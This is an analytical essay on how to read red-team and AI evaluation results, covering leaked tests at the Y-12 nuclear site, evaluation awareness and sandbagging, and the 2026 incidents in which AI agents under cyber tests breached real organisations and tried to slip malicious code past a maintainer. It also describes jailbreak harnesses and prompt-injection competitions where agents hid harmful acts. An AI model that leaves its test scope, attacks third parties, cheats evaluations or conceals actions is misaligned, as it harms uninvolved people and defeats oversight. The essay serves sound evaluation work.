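An exaggerated success is usually easier to expose than a half-hearted failure. A sceptic can ask a team that claims it reached the fuel tanks to do so again in front of witnesses, but can't run a similar check on a team that claims it tried everything and failed. An over-eager red team is therefore less likely to mislead outsiders than a reluctant one, as long as two conditions hold. The sponsor has to set the attackers' starting point beforehand, because an eager team may otherwise give itself a key or password that a real intruder wouldn't have. The team also has to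 report its failed attempts, or one success in 200 tries will look like a reliable way in. Paying the same fee whether or not the attack succeeds removes some of the temptation to exaggerate or hold back.

### The guards who had seen the attack

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and dismantles nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. Live tests there cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the staff simulated most attacks on a computer and used live exercises to check a selection of the simulations. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. When the guards won all four, the site's federal manager became suspicious.

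The Energy Department Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that, the day before the test, two members of the guard force who were to take part watched the computer simulations of all four attacks. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors watched the same simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which of the four attacks was beginning. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

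They did not establish that the guards won because of what the two had seen. They didn't need to, because a win by defenders who may have known the plan doesn't show how they would do without it. The surprising result didn't prove there had been a leak, since the simulations might have been too pessimistic. Live testing was partly meant to check the simulations, which made the leak more harmful. The site wanted the results for its security plan, and if the manager had accepted them, planners might have concluded that the simulations overestimated the danger and left two real weaknesses unfixed.

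The manager had grounds for suspicion only because someone had predicted the outcome beforehand. If the guards had a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of winning each of the two attacks they were expected to lose, and the attacks were independent, they would win both only once in a hundred times. Any organiser can write down a forecast before play and investigate when the result is far from it.

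The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, under several contractors. They said that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and that guards had followed the attackers on their tour of the site, parked trucks where they would provide cover, and swapped weaker colleagues for stronger ones. They also said that some guards had disabled the laser gear that registers hits, by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said that training concentrated on the most vulnerable places, which the tests also attacked, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak.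 That could explain why guards had practised at the right building, but not the reports of tampering with the laser gear.

The guard contractor was Wackenhut Services, whose staff also helped plan the tests that their colleagues then took. Part of its fee depended on how the department rated its performance. This lack of independence made advance knowledge more likely, because people with an interest in the result already knew the test plans. The inspector general asked the department to reconsider whether one contractor should both provide the guards and help plan their tests. Five months after the report, NEI hired Wackenhut's parent company to carry out mock attacks on commercial plants.

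Test material leaked at Y-12 again in 2012. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) covers an inspection the department ordered after a real security breach that July. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, a press account of the findings, the government emailed a test of the guards' knowledge to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". They said they hadn't noticed that the heading identified it as the test key and hadn't meant to cheat. The inspector general found the claim that they hadn't meant to cheat questionable but couldn't disprove it. The email contained no instruction to keep the document secret.

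### Knowledge that leaks without cheating

Defenders can learn a lot about a mock attack beforehand without anyone breaking a rule. GAO staff watched three NRC inspections at two nuclear plants for a 2006 review. Each inspection included several mock attacks. During a safety check before one attack, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up their starting positions. The NRC used the same timetable of day and night attacks each time, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed period began, so a guard who knew the routine could guess when to be alert. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also saw a risk in the agency giving its support contractors a three-year schedule of exercises that they had no operational need for.

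Guards at one plant knew, as they were supposed to, how many attackers the design basis threat specified. In two of the attacks, they left their outer posts once they had counted that many, although the posts covered a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter. The rules of the test gave them reason to think that nobody else was coming, but real attackers could have sent one more person through the gap. NRC inspectors did not accept the plant's defence as proven, and its owner spent $37 million on improvements before the plant passed a second exercise.

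Some advance knowledge is unavoidable, especially where armed guards on real duty must not mistake an exercise for an attack. A sponsor can tell the guards that a test will take place this month and still learn how quickly they react to an alarm. If they know which night, the test no longer shows how alert they are on an ordinary night. If they know the target, the test may still show whether they can hold a building, but not whether they could work out where an attacker was going. Some financial regulators keep a test secret from nearly all of a bank's staff. Where such secrecy would be dangerous, control can announce a long period and attack at an unpredictable time during it, or start the exercise with the guards wherever they happen to be. Wackenhut's managers at Oak Ridge said they had adopted the second method after learning that spare guards had been waiting nearby to join the defence.

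### The terms an AI developer can set

A company that invites outside testers to examine an unreleased AI model usually controls who they are, what they receive and when their access ends. It influences the testing mostly through the terms of access, and readers need to know at least five of those terms to judge the results.

Companies often keep training a model while testers work on it, so the version tested may differ from the version released. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, disclosed that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had examined an early version and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later one. Further training can introduce faults as well as remove them, so both good and bad results on an early version may be out of date by the time of release. A report should therefore name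 the version that testers attacked and describe what changed afterwards.

Testers need time to find out what a model can do. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The scores are therefore best read as a minimum. A developer can get a milder report without hiding anything by giving testers a week when they ask for two months.

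Testers can attack a model with its safeguards on, which is roughly what a customer will use, including any filters that block dangerous requests. They can also turn the safeguards off to learn what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the filters or stole the model. Neither result can replace the other. If testers fail to get instructions for a weapon with the filters on, the model may be unable to produce them, or the filters may have blocked every attempt the testers had time to make. Only a test with the filters off can distinguish between these explanations.

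Paying the tester raises the same problem as letting a sponsor control a war game's budget. A fixed fee is less worrying than the prospect of being invited back, because a tester denied access to future models loses both its income and the subject of its work. Declining the fee therefore solves only part of the problem.

The last is the right to publish. METR's report on GPT-5, in August 2025, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information from the company. That information probably improved the assessment. Readers can't tell what the company would have refused to approve, but they at least know from the disclosure that it had a veto. Vetoes do more harm across a whole field. If ten groups test a model and only the four with reassuring findings get permission to publish, the published record will be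 misleading even if each report is accurate.

A developer can also supply part of the evidence, as OpenAI did when it shared test scores with METR for the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was sensible to use the scores, but a reader should trust the part of the conclusion based on them only as much as figures a company reports about itself.

### When the model has seen the test

An AI model can have advance knowledge of a test in two ways. The first is contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the model's training material. The model is then like a guard who has watched the simulation beforehand, though contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which includes published tests and discussions of their solutions.

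Testers can estimate how much of a published question set a model has memorised by writing new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose the model gets 80 per cent of the published set right and 55 per cent of the new one. If it answers every memorised question correctly and gets 55 per cent of the other published questions right, the share it has memorised, *m*, satisfies *m* + 0.55(1 − *m*) = 0.80, so *m* is about 56 per cent. This estimate depends on the two sets being equally hard. Keeping some questions private from the start is more reliable, but only while they stay private, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to record every question the testers send.

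A model that has never seen a particular test may still recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may notice that the scenario is too tidy or the temptation too convenient. It can then act on what it knows about tests, like the guards who counted the attackers and left their posts. This matters most when the test measures how a model behaves rather than what it knows, since a model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

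In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), Apollo found signs of such awareness in 52 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples, against 0 per cent in a comparison condition. The contrast suggests that something about the sandbagging test prompted the suspicion, since a model that habitually mentions tests would probably have done so in both conditions. It does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, because a model may note that a situation looks artificial and carry on as before. The 52 per cent could also understate awareness, because testers can count only the signs they can detect.

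Even so, the figure limits what a reader can conclude from good behaviour on that test. Suppose that 52 of 100 samples show awareness, and that the model sandbags in 4 samples, all among the other 48. The overall rate is 4 per cent, but the rate among samples with no sign of awareness is more than 8 per cent, which may be the better guide to ordinary use. The separate rates take little work to calculate and are worth reporting. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways.

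A stronger check is to make the test harder to recognise while keeping the task the same. Testers can rebuild a scenario from records of real work, remove the details that marked it as a test, and run both versions. If the model behaves the same way in both, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on detecting the test. If it behaves worse in the realistic version, the original result measured how the model behaves when it detects a test.

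## Scope and safety: limits that protect people without fixing the result

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to hold it among real people and equipment, where it can also do real damage. Organisers must therefore limit what the red team may do, and those limits affect who is likely to win. When control closed the river at the fuel depot, it removed the risk of attackers drowning, but it also meant the guards didn't have to defend against an attack by water. An outsider who reads only that the river was off limits "for safety" can't tell how much the rule helped the guards.

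### Three marks of a safety rule

A limit on the red team protects people without protecting the blue team from defeat if it has three marks:

1. Control sets the limit before play begins.
2. The written rule names the harm it prevents and who would suffer it.
3. When the rule blocks an attack, the umpires work out by argument or simulation how the attack would have gone. They don't count it as a failure.

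The first mark stops control from citing a new danger just after the red team has found a winning move. The ban on cable-cutting at the depot lacks this mark, even though someone could have defended it afterwards because cutting a live cable can kill. Control must still be free to act on dangers that nobody foresaw. When one turns up during play, control should halt the attack and record it as unfinished, because the guards didn't stop it.

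If organizers name the harm a limit is meant to prevent, outsiders can ask whether a narrower limit would have prevented it. If the danger is drowning, for example, a rescue boat might be enough. Outsiders can also spot limits that don't protect anyone's health. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers' refusal to allow a chemical attack protected the exercise's schedule, since the attack would only have been simulated.

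The third mark matters most for the result. Even an honest safety rule gives the defenders unearned wins if every attack it blocks counts as a failure. If the umpires score those attacks fairly, a rule with a dubious motive does little damage. But scoring by argument gives umpires considerable power. When nobody can sensibly estimate how a blocked attack would have gone, the report should list it as untested, and the sponsor can't claim that the defence would have stopped it.

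### Gunfire, hospital pumps and the only way in

An exercise with live ammunition cannot put a human red team in front of the guns. That rule easily has the first two marks, but it removes the adversary altogether, so the Marines added separate contests with blanks in 2018.

Smaller safety rules can tilt a contest either way. Suppose control limits vehicles at the depot to 20 kilometres an hour at night, so that drivers don't run over soldiers lying in the grass. Guards in reserve six kilometres away now need 18 minutes to arrive, instead of the six they would need at 60 kilometres an hour. If the attackers take eleven minutes to reach the tanks, they win because of the speed limit. The umpires can correct this by ruling on when the guards would have arrived without the limit, as long as they make the same correction for the attackers' vehicles.

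Suppose a hospital hires a team to find out whether an intruder could use its network to interfere with the pumps that give patients their drugs. The rules forbid the team to send anything to a pump in use, because a patient might get the wrong dose. The team reaches the computer that manages the pumps and stops there. The hospital can't call this a successful defence, since only the rule stopped the team. It can set up spare pumps and a copy of the management software in a workshop, and let the team continue from the point it had reached. The report should present the workshop findings separately from those on the hospital's network, because a nurse on a ward might notice a change that nobody would notice in a workshop.

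Naming the harm also limits the rule to systems where testing could cause that harm. A nervous administrator may want to put every clinical system off limits, which could cover most of the network. The danger to patients is a reason to exclude the pumps, but not the payroll server.

The case is harder when a safety rule bars the red team from the only route that works. Suppose the depot's gates are very strong and the river is the only real way in. Control closes the river beforehand and names drowning as the harm, and the attackers then fail at the gates six times. The rule has the first two marks, yet a report of six failed attacks would badly mislead the ministry.

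Control can test the river attack in stages. Suppose that swimmers reach the bank unseen in seven out of ten attempts by day, with a rescue boat standing by. In a separate night test, attackers who start from the bank reach the tanks in six out of ten attempts. If the stages are independent, a river attack would succeed about 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because darkness could make the swimmers harder to see or the swim more tiring. But an intruder who has studied the site will choose the river, so the ministry should judge the depot by this estimate rather than average it with the results at the gates.

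### Stopping play

A stop rule, set before play, defines which events halt the exercise, who can call the halt and what happens next. Typical triggers are a serious injury, a real emergency nearby, or an attacker reaching something outside the agreed scope. Anyone present should be able to call a halt, because a soldier who sees a colleague in the water can't wait for permission.

Control is badly placed to decide whether play may continue. It may ignore a danger to stay on schedule, or invent one to help a sponsor who is losing. A safety officer who answers to someone outside the exercise faces less pressure to do either. The officer should be able to stop play and let it restart, but not to move forces, change the rules of the contest or decide who was winning. It also helps if the officer doesn't know the score.

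An AI test may consist of thousands of runs, too many for one person to watch. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside partners to use an automatic monitor when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The partners give the monitor the scope of the exercise. It alerts a person and ends any run that goes outside that scope, but it can enforce only the limits that someone has written down.

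A report on an exercise that stopped early should record when it stopped, who stopped it and why, and where both sides stood then. It should also include the halted attacks in the count. Suppose the guards defeat six attacks out of ten and lose one, and the safety officer halts the other three. Leaving out those three gives the guards a success rate of 86 per cent. The rate over all ten would be between 60 and 90 per cent, depending on how the halted attacks would have ended. If the officer halted them because the attackers were moving fast and getting close, the lower end is more likely.

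When a monitor stops an AI agent's run for breaking its limits, evaluators should record a failure on whether the agent stays within those limits, but an unfinished result on whether it could have solved the task.

### The agents that left their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations that had no part in the tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents spent two months working through several systems before anyone realised what they were doing. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given impossible tasks to more than 1,000 of the agents. Hugging Face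 disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI's public disclosure the next day prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained access to real systems at three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The security firm Irregular supplied the test environments. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

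Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed only when collecting material for METR.

OpenAI had a similar case in a test involving Irregular, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI had told its model GPT-5.6 Sol that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the model exploited a real website. The Indian Express notes that Meta also reported a smaller incident.

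According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected the code.

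| Test | Internet access intended | How it came to light | Time from first known incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | None | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI traced it to its agents | About two months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | None | Anthropic searched old records in July | About three months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | None | Anthropic collected records for METR in August | About seven months |
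| AISI | Open, for downloading tools | AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system | Three days |

Problems in sealed tests went unnoticed for longest, even though these tests should be the easiest to police because any traffic to the outside is a fault. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have revealed the problem sooner. AISI's quicker discovery also supports keeping the safety role separate from control. Its security team raised the alarm, and staff ended every run within an hour, although the team relied on general monitoring not designed for this evaluation.

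### Limits that nobody had written down

AISI's designers never meant the agents to attack strangers, but they hadn't made a rule against it. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explained that it hadn't been clear that models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions. There was some reason to doubt this, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published a finding of cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it showed that agents wouldn't always do what the testers intended.

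Anthropic's test instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limit on where it could look for the hidden data. The company now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the old wording doesn't prohibit an agent that finds one from using it.

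Both the OpenAI and AISI tests also lacked the third mark. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. If a test gives credit only for the solution, an agent in that position can succeed only by leaving the scope. This doesn't fully explain why agents left the scope, because AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

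AISI and Anthropic have both added checks that a task can be solved. Testers could also give credit to an agent that stops when the only route it can see is out of bounds, reports this, and describes the route. They could then try that route in a simulation, as the hospital did with its spare pumps.

The other changes mostly put barriers around the agent. AISI promised monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and finer control of internet access. Anthropic now asks partners to keep tests off the internet by default, to verify this before every evaluation, and to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its enclosure beforehand, under close supervision. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

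Barriers are especially important for AI tests because testers repeat them so often. Six of the 141,006 runs produced an incident, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one more. This estimate assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, since four of the six came from one test whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. Even so, an incident unlikely enough to tolerate in a three-night exercise can become almost certain in a large evaluation programme. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

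### The review of AISI's conduct

In its August account, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still deciding what the review would cover. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no such review, so most of the published judgements on AISI's conduct come from AISI itself.

AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had failed to revisit that judgement as models improved. It also looked for earlier cases, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The admissions are credible because an organisation has little reason to invent faults of this kind, but they don't establish whether AISI found all its faults or whether its remedies work.

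On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the promised changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another government body, and could resume most of its evaluations. Later that month, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that ministers would amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

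Two further studies, one by AISI's researchers and one by Anthropic, appeared on 23 October and were mainly about why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. But AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was an outside reviewer of what the testers did. For its own four incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

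Other testers face the same question about their past work. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four.

### Are isolated tests too artificial?

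AISI had a serious reason for opening the internet connection. Human attackers look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is, and a developer could release a dangerous model because of that result. Evaluation awareness is a second worry, because a model's attacks on people it thinks are simulated may be weak evidence of what it would do to people it recognised as real.

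*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) seems to weaken the second worry. The researchers rebuilt AISI's evaluation as a simulation and ran it again. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Bad behaviour in a simulation is therefore still evidence about the model, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be unreal.

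The study also reproduced the important behaviour without putting any strangers at risk. The researchers may have known what to simulate only because the live incident had already happened, since designers who didn't expect an agent to deceive a software maintainer would probably not have put a maintainer in the scenario. But once testers know about a danger, they can look for it safely in later models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

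Simulations can also be demanding tests of skill. AISI's hardest simulated network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A reviewer should ask how many runs were not completed and why. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

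An open test might reveal more about real defenders, but only by using people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was doing the blue team's job without knowing there was an exercise. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's incidents were more serious, because Claude reached several hundred rows of one company's data and malicious code it had published ran on 15 real systems.

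Testers can get most of the realism without this risk. They can let agents download tools from an approved list and recruit volunteers to play the maintainers, much as companies test employees with fake emails. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so this test didn't need an unrestricted connection for downloading tools, the connection's stated purpose. The open connection also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left messages and material online that agents in later runs found and used, so the 122 runs were not fully separate trials.

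## How much a result proves: effort, repetition and chance

Suppose an exercise at the fuel depot avoids every fault described so far. The attackers choose their own methods, the river is open to them, control doesn't interfere and the umpires are fair. The attackers fail on all three nights. The ministry still doesn't know that the depot is secure, because a better team, a longer exercise or luck might have produced a different result.

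### Why a success by red proves more than a failure

A red team's success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that this team didn't find one with the skills, time and equipment it had. To prove that there is none, the organisers would have to rule out every method an attacker might use, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Even one success doesn't show how often an attack would work. Raiders who slip past a dozing sentry have found a real weakness, but the sentry may doze on only one night in fifty.

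A red team's failures are more informative if the organisers have measured its ability. Control could leave ten deliberate gaps in the depot's defences and count how many the attackers find. A team that finds eight has probably missed about a fifth of any real gaps of the same kind, while a team that finds two has hardly tested the depot. CSET suggests a comparable check for AI models, attacking each one with its safeguards off as well as on.

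Outsiders should also consider the test results of similar systems. AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. So if a company announces that its red team found nothing wrong with a new model's safeguards, it is more likely that the team made too little effort than that the 
model is the first without flaws, unless the company can show that it did something new.

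### How effort changes the score of an AI system

The effort behind a failed attack is hard to measure in the field because two teams given the same number of days may differ greatly in skill. AI testers can measure it better because they can run the same model on the same task with more or fewer resources. How much capability they can elicit from the model depends heavily on the budget and the harness. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and lets it retry.

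AISI varied the token budget in tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into over many steps. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one.

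A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a network might have gone further with more. The testers can report that it failed to complete the attack with 100 million tokens and this harness, but not that it is unable to complete it.

Results from small budgets are most misleading for the hardest attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, in both cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimated that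 the best current models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million.

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line for cyber ability was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked the danger with tests at the smaller budget would overestimate how much time it had to prepare.

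The harness can make a similar difference. A long attack eventually produces more text than a model can consider at once. Some harnesses then replace the earlier steps with a summary, a technique called compaction, so the agent can continue without losing what it has learned. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on cyber ranges with compaction. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the same model's safeguards, an attack pattern that works on many forbidden requests. They then built a harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn to the next, even after a block. Testers who only typed requests one at a time could have underestimated how useful the jailbreak would be to a determined attacker.

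More tokens don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models unusually large budgets on five sets of problems. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely and the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The gain was equally small on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, between 16 million and 30 million tokens. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, which is compatible with the SWE-Bench Pro result if most of the improvement comes early. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work,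 for example by running an exploit to see if it works. Small budgets are therefore especially risky in tests of hacking.

A reviewer can check whether a score has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and divide it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase. They regard less than 1 point as weak growth. A score that went from 60.0 to 60.2 over the last doubling gives about 0.7, so it has nearly levelled off. A score that went from 60 to 63 gives about 10, which means the testers stopped too early. Even a level score applies to only one harness, and a better harness might raise it.

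Testers can also exaggerate a danger if their budget is larger than a realistic attacker's, according to OpenAI, which suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and works one time in 50, a success costs $1,000 on average. That would deter most pranksters but not a gang trying to rob a bank.

### What 60 failures leave open

Suppose red attacks 60 times and never succeeds. To work out how high the chance of success could still be, assume that every attempt has the same chance *p* and that no attempt affects another:

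1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*.
2. All 60 fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰.
3. Find the rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke, by setting (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05.
4. The 60th root of 0.05 is about 0.951, so *p* is about 0.049, or roughly 5 per cent.

If red's chance of success on each attempt were above 5 per cent, it would fail all 60 times in fewer than one exercise in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 5 per cent the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit, giving 1 per cent after 300 attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

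If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of another 60 will succeed is about 95 per cent. A defence that stopped all of the first 60 attempts could therefore still be almost certain to fail during the next 60. This is the worst case that the record allows, and the true rate may be far lower. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after seeing 60 attempts fail, put the chance of at least one success in the next 60 at about half.

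A record of failed attacks is more reassuring when real attackers can make only a few attempts. Sixty failed raids on a fuel depot would be impressive because real raiders risk arrest each time, but sixty failed prompts are very little evidence about an AI model that anyone can prompt for hours.

### When one attempt affects the next

When attackers adapt, their attempts aren't independent, because their chance of success can rise as they learn from each failure. Their next 60 attempts may succeed more often than the calculation allows. But a team that tries its best ideas first may do worse in its next 60. A new team with different ideas would not have used up its best ones.

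Sixty attempts may also test very few ideas. If red tries six methods ten times each, and every try at a given method has the same outcome, the exercise contains only six independent trials. The upper limit on the success rate is then 39 per cent instead of 5.

To measure how much models gain from feedback, McFadyen and colleagues let them submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further submissions raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points when the models learned only that their answer had been saved, and by about 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. The models were answering questions, not attacking a defence, but an attacker who can see whether an attack worked has a similar advantage.

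The length of each attempt matters too. Dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate tries, instead of using them all on one, raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath it made little difference, and three of the newest models did worse. A reviewer who reads that the red team made 60 attempts therefore needs to know how long each one lasted and what the attackers learned between attempts.

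### Public competitions and bounties

An open competition attracts people with a wider range of skills and ideas than a single team can easily match. The security company Gray Swan has run two large ones for attacks on AI agents. One was a challenge held with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) gives the results, and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the number of entrants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, the hijacking competition that CAISI helped to analyse.

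| | 2025 challenge | Hijacking competition |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the hijacking competition, contestants had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful act, and in most scenarios its final reply also had to conceal what it had done. A program checked the agent's actions, and a second judge scored the reply. The organisers gave each contestant a different set of random aliases for the models so that people couldn't concentrate on a famous model.

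Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5 per cent, a tester who made 60 independent attempts would have about a 74 per cent chance of failing every time. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, the tester would need about 600 attempts, roughly as many as the average contestant made against all the models combined.

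The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. The lower rate includes unfinished experiments, while the higher one leaves out attacks that contestants didn't think worth submitting. Neither rate measures the chance that a particular user's agent will be hijacked.

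Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, but this does not establish that the attempts were independent. A steady overall success rate can hide experts who are improving among newcomers who keep failing, and the organisers also introduced new scenarios during the competition. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that contestants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another.

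The researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. They note that contestants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers would have to find this out. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed, but "upper bound" is too strong, because more skilled attackers might have done better under the same rules. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair, so the versions customers use may be more or less resistant.

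The 2025 challenge shows that an agent can be poorly protected even when attacks on it have a low success rate. The organisers built a test from the contestants' attacks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that these attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time across the agents tested. Most attempts fail while attackers are searching for a method, but once they find one they can reuse it.

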